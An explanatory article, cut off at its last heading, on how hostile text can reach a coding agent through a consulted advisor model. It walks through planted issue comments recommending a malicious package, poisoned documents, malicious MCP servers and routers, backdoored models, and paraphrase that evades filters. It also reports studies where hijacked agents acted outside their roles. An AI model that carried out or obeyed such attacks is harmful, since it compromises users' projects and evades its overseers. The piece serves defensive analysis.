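# Prompt injection through one model's advice to another: how adversarial text can reach a coding agent's actions

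## How one model consults another, and what prompt injection is

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project with some independence, reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results. Several products now let the agent pause during a task and ask a second model for advice. The second model reads some account of the work and returns text, which becomes part of the agent's context. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. If an attacker has influenced what the second model reads or returns, the agent may edit files or run commands as the attacker wants, acting on advice from a model that its developer chose as a source of help.

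The executor is the model that carries out the task and can call tools. The advisor is the model that the executor consults. A consultation is a call from the executor to the advisor, and advice is the text that the advisor returns.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it does everything else. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this software the "agent harness", which consists of the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails.

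The loop begins when the harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model can take into account at that point. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the record of the work so far. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a file to open or a shell command to run. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the context as a tool result and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. The record of messages, tool calls and tool results is called the transcript.

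Suppose a developer asks the executor to fix a failing test that checks whether a network client tries again after a failed request. The executor opens the test, runs it, reads the error and then opens the issue on the project's public tracker where users have reported the fault. In a comment under the issue, an attacker has recommended a package they control, "retrykit", as the simple way to handle retries correctly. The executor consults an advisor before it edits anything.

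The package in the example is invented. It is unrelated to the real library of the same name, *retrykit*, which inmyuse describes as retry logic and circuit breakers for Python and TypeScript.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of research on such attacks, distinguishes two kinds by how the text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker supplies malicious instructions through the model's main input channel, for instance by typing them into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in outside material that the model will read while working, such as a README file, a web page or a comment on an issue.

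Most accounts credit the programmer Simon Willison with naming prompt injection in September 2022. He based the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Maloyan and Namiot cite a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues for the term "indirect prompt injection", which that paper brought into use.

The analogy with databases is only partial. A database programmer can stop the attack by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives both as one run of text. Maloyan and Namiot identify this as the root of the problem. A harness can label tool results, but the label is more text in the same context, and it helps only as far as the model has been trained to follow it.

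An attacker needs very little access to try this. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model can post issues, pull requests and code comments and publish documentation or web pages, but cannot get into private repositories. None of the attackers they consider can change the agent's system prompt or intercept what the user types. The author of the retrykit comment has the weakest attacker's access, plus an account on a public package registry. The comment author's aim falls under what Maloyan and Namiot call code injection, which covers backdoors, malware and supply-chain attacks.

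The comment also need not look like an attack. A filter or an attentive reader can spot injections that give the machine direct orders, but a package recommendation looks like the ordinary help that strangers give each other on issue trackers. The comment fits better in Maloyan and Namiot's category for implied instructions than among direct orders. They also list spread from one agent to another as a way an attack can propagate, but they do not list advice from a consulted model as a delivery route.

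### Consultation, delegation, orchestration and review

Developers combine models in several ways, and the differences bear on where hostile text can travel.

In a consultation, the executor sends context to the advisor, receives text back and decides what to do. For the failing test, the advisor might write that the delay between attempts looks wrong and that the executor should check which clock the test uses. The executor still has to choose a fix and make the edit.

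In delegation, the second model does the work itself by opening the files, writing the fix and returning the changes. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, delegates through subagents. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* distinguishes advisors from subagents by how long the stronger model runs. An advisor runs at decision points in the middle of a task, while a subagent runs for the whole subtask. Subagents in Claude Code inherit the advisor setting, so they may also consult an advisor while they work.

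In orchestration, one model splits a job into parts and directs other models to carry them out. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents consultation as the inverse, because the smaller model drives the task and turns to a larger one, the advisor, only when it needs to. By design, the advisor's text doesn't assign work.

In a review, the second model judges finished work and returns a verdict or a list of faults. In practice, review and consultation overlap. Anthropic recommends that a coding executor call its advisor one last time after the files are written and the tests have run, and this consultation serves as a review. A reviewer's findings also often go straight back to an agent that uses them as advice for editing the code again. The distinction matters little to an attacker as long as the text returns to a model that can use tools.

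### A call to Anthropic's advisor tool, step by step

Anthropic released its advisor tool in beta on 9 April 2026. In a request to a Claude model, called the executor, a developer adds the advisor to the list of tools and names the model that will give advice, which must be at least as capable as the executor. The executor then decides when to call the advisor. *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the sequence.

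The executor first emits a tool call with the name "advisor" and an empty input. An ordinary tool call carries arguments, but this one only determines when the consultation happens, and the advisor would not see anything the executor put in the input. The executor can write a question in its visible text just before the call, since that text is part of the transcript, but it can't limit what is sent with the question. In the retry case, it can't leave out the comment about retrykit, even if it has already found the comment suspicious.

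Anthropic's server then starts a separate run of the advisor model, under a system prompt that Anthropic supplies. The server passes it the executor's full transcript as quoted context: the developer's system prompt, the tool definitions, the earlier turns, the tool results and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The documentation is clear that the server sends the whole transcript, although the launch post referred to "curated context". The issue comment is part of a tool result, so the advisor receives it too.

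"Quoted" means that the advisor receives all this as material about another model's task, not as messages addressed to itself. Words inside the quoted transcript can still steer the advisor's output. For developers who want shorter advice, Anthropic suggests adding a line to the user's message that addresses the advisor directly and asks for fewer than 80 words. It reports that the advisor follows such lines much more reliably than third-person descriptions of what is wanted. This is a legitimate use of text from the user, and it does not show whether a line inside a tool result would influence the advisor as strongly.

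The advisor works without tools, so it cannot open a file, run the test or look up who published a package and when. This limits the harm it can do by itself and keeps new hostile material from reaching it during the call, but it also means the advisor has to judge the retrykit recommendation from the transcript and its training. The server drops the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, or a few hundred words.

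The executor receives the advice in its context as a tool result and continues. If the advisor is overloaded or the transcript is too long for it, the consultation fails, and the executor receives an error code and continues without advice.

All of this normally happens inside a single request to Anthropic's servers, so the developer's software cannot inspect the advice before it reaches the executor. The software can next intervene when the executor calls a tool that runs on the developer's side, such as a file edit or a shell command. By then the executor has already read the advice and used it.

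For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests a system prompt that produces around two to three consultations per task. Under this prompt, the executor first finds files and fetches sources, then consults the advisor before writing anything. It consults again when it is stuck or about to change its approach, and once more before it declares the task done. Reading first gives the advisor context to work with, but it also means that the first consultation comes just after the executor has done the reading in which it is most likely to pick up outside text. In the example, the issue and its comments are among the most recent items in the transcript.

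Developers must also send earlier advice back unchanged with each later request, and it can remain in the history even after they remove the advisor from the list of tools. A bad recommendation from the first consultation is therefore still in the context when the executor writes its last file.

### Advice that the developer's software cannot read

Some advisor models return encrypted advice. When the advisor is the newest model in Anthropic's Opus line, the result contains a block of ciphertext instead of readable text. The developer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and puts the full advice into the executor's prompt as plain text. The developer's logs, filters and monitoring tools can't access the advice, only the fact that a consultation took place and the number of tokens it used.

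A developer who wants to read the advice can choose another advisor, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says returns plain text. Claude Code shows one line while a consultation is running and another when it has finished. Users can press a key to open the advice if the advisor, in Anthropic's words, "returned readable guidance".

If the executor in the retry example installs retrykit, an investigator will want to know whether the idea came from the issue comment alone or whether the advisor endorsed it. The investigator can check this in the transcript if the advisor's reply is in plain text. If the reply is encrypted, the investigator has only the issue comment, a record that the executor consulted the advisor, and whatever the executor later wrote about its reasons.

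### Why developers add an advisor

Having a cheaper model consult a more capable one can reduce cost while maintaining quality. Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet model families are cheaper, while its Opus and Fable families are more capable. Most steps in a long coding task are routine, and a cheap model can do them. The more capable model is worth its price for the few decisions that determine whether the result is any good.

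At launch, Anthropic reported that Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone ran with extended reasoning on, while the run with an advisor had it off and used a system prompt that Anthropic had written for the purpose. Some of the saving may come from the missing reasoning and some of the gain from the prompt. The result on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 difficult web research problems, is easier to interpret because every run had reasoning off. Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor.

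Later figures also support this. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor comes within 10% of Fable 5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives the same result as about 92% of Fable 5's performance and adds that the executor called the advisor roughly once per task. It also reports Anthropic's finding that orchestration, with Fable 5 as planner and Sonnet 5 models as workers, reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. That result is from a different benchmark, BrowseComp, so these figures can't be used to rank the two patterns.

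Anthropic measured all of these numbers on its own product. It also reports that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's, and that more consulting is not always better. On an internal coding benchmark, a prompt that pushed Haiku to consult before its first change to any file raised the model's pass rate by roughly 7.5 percentage points, but a close variant lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a browsing benchmark. These results still give developers a fair reason to switch the advisor on for coding work, and perhaps to require a consultation before the first edit. Under that rule, the executor always receives advice before it changes any file.

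### Calling another company's model

Other tools let a coding agent call a model from a different company. The argument for them is that a model reviewing its own work tends to miss its own errors, while a model with different training may catch some of them. These tools differ from Anthropic's in what the second model can read.

OpenAI released a plugin for Claude Code on 30 March 2026, according to Vaughan's *codex-plugin-cc* (2026). The plugin connects Claude Code to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* lists three functions: a standard code review, an "adversarial review" that challenges the design, and delegation of whole tasks to Codex in the background. An optional gate stops Claude Code from finishing until Codex has approved the changes.

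For a small change, the plugin sends Codex the full diff, a list of the lines added and removed. For a large change, it sends a summary, and Codex reads the files itself. Codex also runs with the user's existing settings, which Vaughan says include any MCP servers (connections to outside tools and data). Two developers with the same plugin may therefore have second models with access to quite different tools and data.

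The security firm Trail of Bits publishes *Second Opinion*, a set of code review instructions for Claude Code. Claude Code captures a diff, sends it to Codex or Google's Antigravity, and presents the findings without applying any fixes. Each finding has a severity, a location and a suggested correction. The review prompt includes the project's own instruction files unless the user excludes them, and Trail of Bits directs the agent to keep the user's requirements separate from repository content in that prompt.

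The closest match to Anthropic's tool is *codex-in-claude*, a third-party plugin by briandconnelly. The plugin, which its developer labels an early alpha version, has separate functions for consulting, reviewing and delegating. A consultation takes a question and optional context, and Codex answers from a read-only sandbox, where it can read the project but not change it. Codex does delegated work in a temporary copy of the repository, and its changes reach the original only if someone applies the resulting diff. The developer tells users to treat whatever Codex returns as "claims to verify". The same developer's *claude-in-codex* reverses the roles, so Codex does the work and Claude advises as a read-only reviewer with a limited selection of context.

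With codex-in-claude, the executor's side writes the question, and no server forwards the transcript. If the question about the failing test doesn't mention the issue comment, the comment stays out of the prompt that Codex receives. Less of the executor's context therefore reaches the advisor through the prompt than in Anthropic's arrangement. But Codex can open files in the repository on its own, so a hostile passage in a README or in the notes of a bundled dependency could reach it even if the executor never read that file. The read-only sandbox prevents Codex from writing to the project but doesn't restrict what it writes in its answer.

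Web access increases the risk further. OpenAI warns in its Codex documentation that, with network access or web search enabled, prompt injection can cause the agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. A Codex advisor that inherits these settings could look up retrykit on the public registry, which Anthropic's advisor cannot do, and might find that the package is a week old and has no other users. But it could also open a page that the attacker wrote to vouch for the package.

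## How adversarial text gets into a model's advice

Hostile content can enter advice at four points: in the transcript that the executor's side forwards, in material the advisor looks up for itself, in the advisor's reply on its way back, and in the advisor model itself. The access an attacker needs varies widely among these points. Posting a comment on a public issue tracker requires a free account, while tampering with a model requires access to its training or to the channel that distributes it.

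### Text already in the transcript

The retrykit comment takes the easiest route for an attacker, who only has to control something the executor will read before the consultation, such as an issue comment, a README or a web page. The attacker doesn't need to know that an advisor exists. Anthropic's tool then passes the comment to the advisor automatically, while codex-in-claude passes it on only if the question includes it.

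The comment still has to affect what the advisor writes. The best evidence that it could is that Anthropic reports success with lines addressed directly to the advisor, which also reach it as quoted context. An attacker might put such a line in an issue comment, where it could shape the advice even if the executor doesn't act on it directly.

Anthropic's test used a harmless request, though, and the most effective of the tested placements was the user's message. Developers train models to follow users and to distrust instructions in tool results, so the same request in an issue comment may well have less effect. Anthropic publishes no success rate for either placement.

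### Material the advisor finds for itself

If the advisor can open files or search the web, the attacker can plant text there instead. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) list web pages, documents, databases and API responses as carriers, and note that text in a database can remain inactive until a model processes it. In one attack in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the attacker alters a document in an agent's knowledge base and waits for an ordinary user's request to make the agent retrieve it. The researchers put the whole hostile text in a single passage to make retrieval more likely.

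An attacker targeting a Codex advisor also has to get the advisor to open the right page. This is fairly easy in the retrykit case, because the attacker chose the package's name and can expect a careful advisor to search for it.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents and tried 50 hostile texts for each type of attack. Poisoned documents made the agent that retrieves them act outside its role in 48% of attempts, and poisoned API responses did the same to the coding agent in 44%. These are the highest rates among the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), all well behind current ones. The figures show that the route works, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work today.

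A Codex advisor can read a hostile page with its own tools, and that page may never appear in the executor's transcript. Anthropic's advisor has no tools, so it cannot fetch pages itself.

### Tool servers that falsify the reply

A developer can also connect an advisor through an MCP server that someone else wrote or runs. Whoever controls the server controls the reply, even if the model behind it is trustworthy. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) includes this kind of attack, called "puppet server", in which a malicious server returns content that steers the agent towards a more privileged tool. A fake advisor would not need its own access to files or commands, because the executor already has it.

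Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, compared text that such a server puts in a tool's description, which the model reads at the start, with text it puts in the result the tool returns. With Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, a command planted in the description never ran in ten attempts. When the researchers used the description only to get the tool called and put the command in the result, it ran in nine of ten. Cursor, another coding agent, had the same results with GPT-5, but a third agent, Cline, resisted both versions with GPT-5.

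Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, and the products date from 2025. The returned text was also disguised as a step in setting up a tool, not as advice on a coding problem. But advice also reaches the executor as a tool result.

A server's good record is weak protection. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a test server that works properly at first and switches to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. Koi Security found a real case in postmark-mcp, a package that imitated the official server of the email service Postmark. It worked as expected for 15 versions and then began copying users' outgoing emails to its author. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and reports that researchers described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The case shows that developers will install and recommend a server from an impostor, although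 it isn't an example of falsified advice, because the package tampered with outgoing messages and left the replies unchanged.

### Routers between the developer and the model

Many developers reach models through a router, a service that passes requests from one address to several providers. The router ends the developer's encrypted connection and opens its own to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the router can therefore read the whole exchange, and that the agent cannot tell whether the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

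Some routers already abuse this position. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* and found that nine injected malicious code. Two used triggers to evade detection, and 17 routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. According to Liu and colleagues, no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would expose an altered reply.

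Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, built a router that inserted malicious tool calls into replies to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They ran each configuration 1,200 times, with 400 malicious calls on each of three programming tasks. The agents' built-in protections stopped none of the calls. Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only, failed because the restriction exists only as an instruction in the prompt. Automatic reviews also failed because the review requests passed through the same router.

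An attacker in that position doesn't need to falsify advice, because the router can write commands straight into the executor's output. Falsifying advice becomes the attacker's best option when the router handles only the advisor's traffic, for example if a plugin calls the second model through a cheap reseller. The attacker then has to persuade the executor with text. Fu and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so their result isn't a success rate for falsified advice.

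In Anthropic's tool, the consultation takes place on Anthropic's servers, so no outside router sits between the two models. But developers send old advice back with every later request, and a router on that path could in principle edit the advice if it is in plain text. Encrypted advice would be much harder to alter for a particular purpose, although encryption also makes investigation harder.

### A tampered advisor model

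To compromise the advising model itself, an attacker must control its training data, its weights or the place where developers download it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned models on hubs such as Hugging Face can contain malicious behaviour that only a trigger activates. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) adds that insiders at a cloud provider or a developer can change a model's parameters or replace the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on backdoors in the supply chain for agents, cites work by Alexandra Souly and colleagues whose title states that poisoning requires "a near-constant number of poison samples". If so, an attacker would not need to control a fixed share of the training data as the training set grows.

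A backdoored advisor could recommend retrykit whenever a task mentions failed network requests. Neither the issue tracker nor the transcript before the consultation would contain adversarial text. The risk is greatest for developers who download an open model to get a cheap second opinion. With a closed model, the attacker would have to compromise the provider's training or infrastructure.

### Copied instructions, restated instructions and false evidence

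Suppose the attacker edits the issue comment to tell any model reading it to install retrykit. The advisor might copy that instruction into its reply word for word, or it might comply in its own words by advising the executor to replace the hand-written retry code with retrykit. Both are prompt injection, because the advisor has followed the attacker's instruction instead of doing its job.

Now suppose the comment contains no instruction, only a false report that retrykit fixed exactly this fault, and a few other accounts agree. The advisor weighs the reports and recommends the package because they support it. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect with API data, where an attacker can make the model's answer misleading by inserting, replacing or deleting fields in a response. Misleading the advisor this way is deception, but it isn't prompt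 injection in the sense used here, because the advisor did what its developer asked and got the facts wrong.

Maloyan and Namiot use a broader definition, and their category for implied instructions would include the original comment. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing defences, because a filter that looks for instructions won't detect a false report that contains none.

It may not be possible to tell from the advisor's text alone which of these happened, because a restated instruction and an honest mistake can produce the same sentence about retrykit, and Anthropic's server discards the advisor's reasoning. A researcher could distinguish them by removing the instruction from the comment, leaving its false claims in place, and running the consultation again several times. If the advisor still recommends retrykit as often, the false claims were enough to produce the recommendation.

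Fu and colleagues separate router attacks from prompt injection because the provider's model may produce a harmless reply that the router then changes. In that case, nobody has injected anything into the advisor. But if the altered advice contains the attacker's instruction and the executor follows it, this is prompt injection against the executor. The same is true if the instruction comes from a backdoored advisor. If a router writes a malicious tool call directly into the executor's output, this isn't prompt injection against either model, because the attacker didn't have to get a model to follow an instruction.

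### "Prompt Infection" and later work

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early demonstration of hostile instructions passing from one model to another within one application. Lee and Tiwari used chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing an attack, and later agents with roles such as strategist, editor and writer worked on its output.

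The "infection" is text that directs each model to carry out a task and to reproduce the whole text for the next model. Lee and Tiwari compared it with a version that doesn't copy itself and only gets the first agent to state an instruction, which the second agent then receives. When all agents shared the full message history, the self-copying version did better in most attacks other than data theft. When agents saw only part of their predecessors' history, the self-copying version's success rate fell by about 20%, and the simpler version struggled to get past two agents.

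Consultation needs only one such step, from advisor to executor, so the simpler version is the closer parallel. Its failure over longer chains gives little reassurance to someone using an advisor. Anthropic's tool also resembles the setting with a shared history, because the executor has already read whatever the advisor reads in the transcript.

The parallel is also loose because Lee and Tiwari tested document-processing chains with models that are now old, and no agent in them could weigh advice and reject it. They also found that attacks sometimes failed because a model copied the text incompletely. The more capable GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was more dangerous once hijacked because it made fewer copying errors.

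Later research focused less on self-copying text and more on the trust one agent places in another's message. Paul and Nandy tested that trust separately. When a compromised agent put instructions in its output, the receiving agent acted outside its role in 36% of attempts, and in 34% when the output imitated the format of a system message. Both rates come from the same older models, and each is again the highest of three. These tests resemble consultation more than the infection tests do, because the attack can succeed without spreading further, but the agents still worked on an assigned pipeline.

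### What restating removes

When the advisor restates the attacker's point in its own words, a filter for known attack phrases won't match the advice, and neither will a log search for sentences from the comment. Paraphrasing can also hurt the attacker, since an attack that depends on exact copying fails. The retrykit attack still works after almost any paraphrase because only the package's name has to get through.

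Better wording sometimes makes an attack no harder to catch. Fu and colleagues had four models review tool calls over a connection that bypassed the router. The reviewers blocked 40% to 51% of malicious calls that the router had appended to a reply, and 42% to 52% when it had also rewritten the explanation to match. But these reviewers could see the malicious call, while the executor reading the retrykit advice sees only a plausible suggestion.

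Restating a claim also removes its source label. A harness can label the issue comment as outside material, but advice based on the comment arrives labeled as the advisor's. The executor might still trace the advice to the comment if the comment is in its own context. It can't trace the advice to its source when a Codex advisor found the claim on a web page and didn't mention the page.

The change of speaker probably matters most. Attackers already try to gain a trusted speaker's standing by forgery. For example, *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists tool responses that pose as messages from a user or a trusted component. When a model restates an attacker's text as advice, the attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because a trusted component did write the message. Anthropic's suggested system prompt for coding tells the executor to give advice "serious weight". The recommendation for retrykit also now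 seems to come from two sources, a user on the issue tracker and a more capable model, although the model may have relied only on the user's comment.

Naming the sender does little to help with this. When Lee and Tiwari added only the sending agent's name to the front of each message, the attack success rate fell by just 5%. Paul and Nandy attached a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task and the earlier contributors. They report that attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature can expose a forged message, but an advisor that restates the retrykit comment in good faith would still sign its recommendation correctly. The record would include the comment's author only if the system had logged the comment as a contributor.

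## Advice, instructions and commands

An advisor that repeats the retrykit recommendation in good faith does not give an order or run any software, but the package may still end up in the project. The words "install retrykit" can be an instruction, advice or part of a command, and each takes effect for a different reason.

An instruction has authority because of who issued it. If the user types "install retrykit", the executor should normally do it, because the user decides what goes into the project and doesn't have to give a reason. Advice has influence because of its reasons or its source's competence. If the advisor writes the same words, the executor should install the package only if that looks like a good way to fix the failing test. A command has effect because software executes it. Once the executor makes a tool call to run the package manager, the harness carries it out, whether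 or not it was a good idea.

It is more useful to distinguish advice, instructions and commands by what would remove their force than by grammar, since people often phrase advice as an order ("check which clock the test uses"). An instruction loses its authority if someone other than the user wrote it. Advice can keep its force even then, because a good argument for checking the clock is still good when it comes from a stranger. A command stops only if something outside the model blocks it, such as a permission check or a person at a confirmation prompt.

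Advice also varies in how much it relies on reasons and how much on the advisor's competence. The executor can check the reason in "Use retrykit, because the current code resets its delay after every failure" against the code, but if the advice is only "Use retrykit here", it has to rely entirely on the advisor's competence.

### Why a model receives instructions and advice as the same kind of input

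The advisor's reply returns as a tool result and becomes part of the same text as the user's request. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only role markers separate the sources in that text, and that the model processes all of it through the same attention mechanism.

Training makes a difference, and a later section reports the measurements. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, their more effective attack method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and in about 5% against GPT-5. But the attacker's goal in these tests was an action the user hadn't asked for, such as sending an email to a stranger. A model could become very good at refusing such orders and still accept a bad recommendation for how to do the user's own task.

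Commands are different because the harness determines which text is treated as a command. In a typical harness, a shell command in the advisor's reply stays plain text unless the executor repeats it in a tool call. A developer can therefore use ordinary software to enforce the boundary between advice and commands, but has to rely on the model's training for the boundary between advice and instructions.

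### What the published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to treat text from different sources. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of its document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and weak defaults. The lowest category, "No Authority", contains tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone's message. The model should not follow instructions found there unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. An early version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required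 models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information.

The authority a user delegates to a document also has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to point out the suspicious steps and ask the user before it changes anything.

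OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", although manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, previously a fixed rule, now has user-level authority. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, but an advisor can't, because its text has no authority.

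Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches a similar result in different terms. Claude acts on behalf of "principals", who are Anthropic, the operator (the developer who builds on the model) and the user. Search results, documents and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. The same applies to what a subagent returns to the Claude model that directs it. Claude also doesn't have to follow instructions from AI agents it works with that are not its principals.

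Anthropic wrote this version of the constitution three months before it released the advisor tool. The tool's advice arrives as a tool result from another Claude model, much like a subagent's output, so under the constitution's definitions it is a conversational input with no authority. It can still influence the executor a great deal. Anthropic says Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. An executor could easily trust its own developer's advisor and be sceptical of the issue comment, even when the advice came from the comment.

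Both companies thus give a firm answer on whether the executor must obey such text, but leave it to the model's judgment whether to believe it. A manipulated recommendation can work if the executor simply believes it. Ranking instructions by authority also does little to help here, because, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, authority levels exist to resolve conflicts between instructions. "Fix the failing test" doesn't conflict with "use retrykit". If the user had written "fix the failing test and add no new dependencies", the advice would contradict the user's instruction, which should take precedence.

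Developers can give advice something closer to authority. Anthropic's suggested instruction to give advice "serious weight" is a developer-level instruction, but it is best read as a statement about the advisor's competence. The optional gate in OpenAI's plugin for Claude Code goes further, because a user who turns it on gives Codex power over when the work may end.

### The argument that useful advice gives an attacker a route

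The danger in advice doesn't depend on the executor mistaking it for an order. The argument runs as follows:

1. Useful advice must be able to change what the executor does.
2. The executor often cannot verify the advice, or it would not need it.
3. An attacker can sometimes shape the advice.
4. Therefore an attacker can sometimes change what the executor does without issuing any instruction.

Advice is useful only if it can change what the executor does. This is true even of advice that confirms a plan, because confirmation is useful only if disagreement would have led the executor to do something else. Developers do have some choice over how much advice can change. They could restrict it to pointers, such as "look at how the delay is calculated", and have the executor act only on what it then finds in the code. This would keep the name retrykit out of the advice, but it would also lose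 some of the value of consultation. Haiku's score on BrowseComp more than doubled with an Opus advisor, which is hard to explain unless the advice often changed what Haiku did.

The claim about verification is the weakest as stated, because checking a suggestion can be far easier than producing one. A person who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. An executor that would never have thought of the clock can change it, run the test and see whether it passes. The claim that an executor consults only when it has to is also wrong, because Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding has it consult at set points in the task, including some where it could have managed alone.

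However, a test only checks the behaviour that someone wrote it to check. If the executor installs retrykit and the test passes, it has learned that the package retries failed requests, but not whether the package does anything else. A competent attacker would make sure that the retries work. The postmark-mcp package passed this kind of check for 15 versions. To rule out unwanted behaviour, the executor would have to read all of the code, including whatever the package downloads later. The executor may also have to rely on the attacker's own documentation for part of the check.

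The claim should therefore be only that the executor often does not verify the property the attacker cares about. This narrower claim is enough for the argument, and it covers executors that could have checked but didn't. How often executors defer without checking has to be measured, which the next section discusses.

Nobody has shown how often an attacker can shape the advisor's advice. There is good reason to doubt that the attack is common, because the advisor is usually the more capable model, its developer has trained it to distrust instructions in tool results, and the published success rates come from other settings and mostly from older models. But the argument depends only on the attack being possible, and a false report with no instruction in it avoids that training altogether.

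The argument also has a gap, because "often" and "sometimes" could describe different occasions. Attackers might shape only the advice that executors verify. We could reasonably hope for this if errors in advice were random, but an attacker chooses what to plant and will prefer a claim that is easy to act on and tedious to check.

Following the published rules perfectly would not close this route, because an executor could give the advice no authority and still install retrykit because it believed the advice. The example doesn't show how often this happens, or that the advisor made things worse, since the executor might have installed the package after reading the comment by itself. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that a wrong recommendation can have more serious consequences when an agent is authorised to act on it and not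 merely display it.

### The same words from an honest and a manipulated advisor

Suppose two advisors both write "install retrykit", one after weighing the alternatives honestly and the other because an attacker steered it. If the rest of the executor's context is the same, the executor will install the package with the same probability in both cases, because a model's output depends only on its context. More training can make the executor less likely to follow any such advice, but it can't teach the executor to accept one copy and reject the other. To distinguish them, the executor needs further evidence, such as the package's age and publisher or a record of what the advisor had read.

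Without that evidence, the executor can only judge whether following the advice is worth the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is manipulated, *B* the benefit of following honest advice and *H* the harm of following manipulated advice. Following the advice is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, so *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a malicious package would do a thousand times as much harm as a good one saves in effort, the limit is about one in a thousand. For a change to the test's clock, which the executor can undo in seconds, the limit is much higher. The executor should therefore demand more evidence as the possible harm grows, even if it trusts the advisor equally in both cases.

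### Advice that contains a code block

A code block in advice looks like a command, but it does not run until the executor copies it into a file edit or a shell call. If the executor copies the block without reading it, the advisor has in effect written the command.

Harness settings also matter. One of OpenAI's examples is a coding app with an "auto-apply code" option. If the user selects it, the model's changes appear directly in the editor. If a developer connected an advisor in the same way, its code would take effect as soon as it arrived, and the arrangement would be delegation regardless of its name.

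A short code block is often safer than a package name because the executor can read ten lines of retry code and see everything they do. Following the advice "install retrykit" brings in code that neither model has read and that the attacker can change in the next release.

### Advice to stop and declare the task complete

Sometimes the attacker wants the executor to do nothing. Suppose the task is to fix a security hole, and the attacker has planted a comment claiming that an earlier release already fixed it. At the final consultation, the advisor tells the executor that the work is done. If the executor agrees, it makes no further tool calls, so a monitor that inspects only commands has nothing to inspect. The user then believes the hole has been fixed when it is still there.

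Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but advice to stop can still do harm if it includes a false claim. Anthropic says that Claude can be less wary of unverified text that purports to come from the operator if following it would make Claude more cautious. It wrote this about text in the user's messages, and its example is a request to avoid swearing. The principle extends well to "stop and tell the user what is unfinished", which loses some time at worst, but not to "declare the task complete", which adds a factual claim. An executor should require evidence for that claim, just as it would for a claim that a package is safe.

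### The confused deputy

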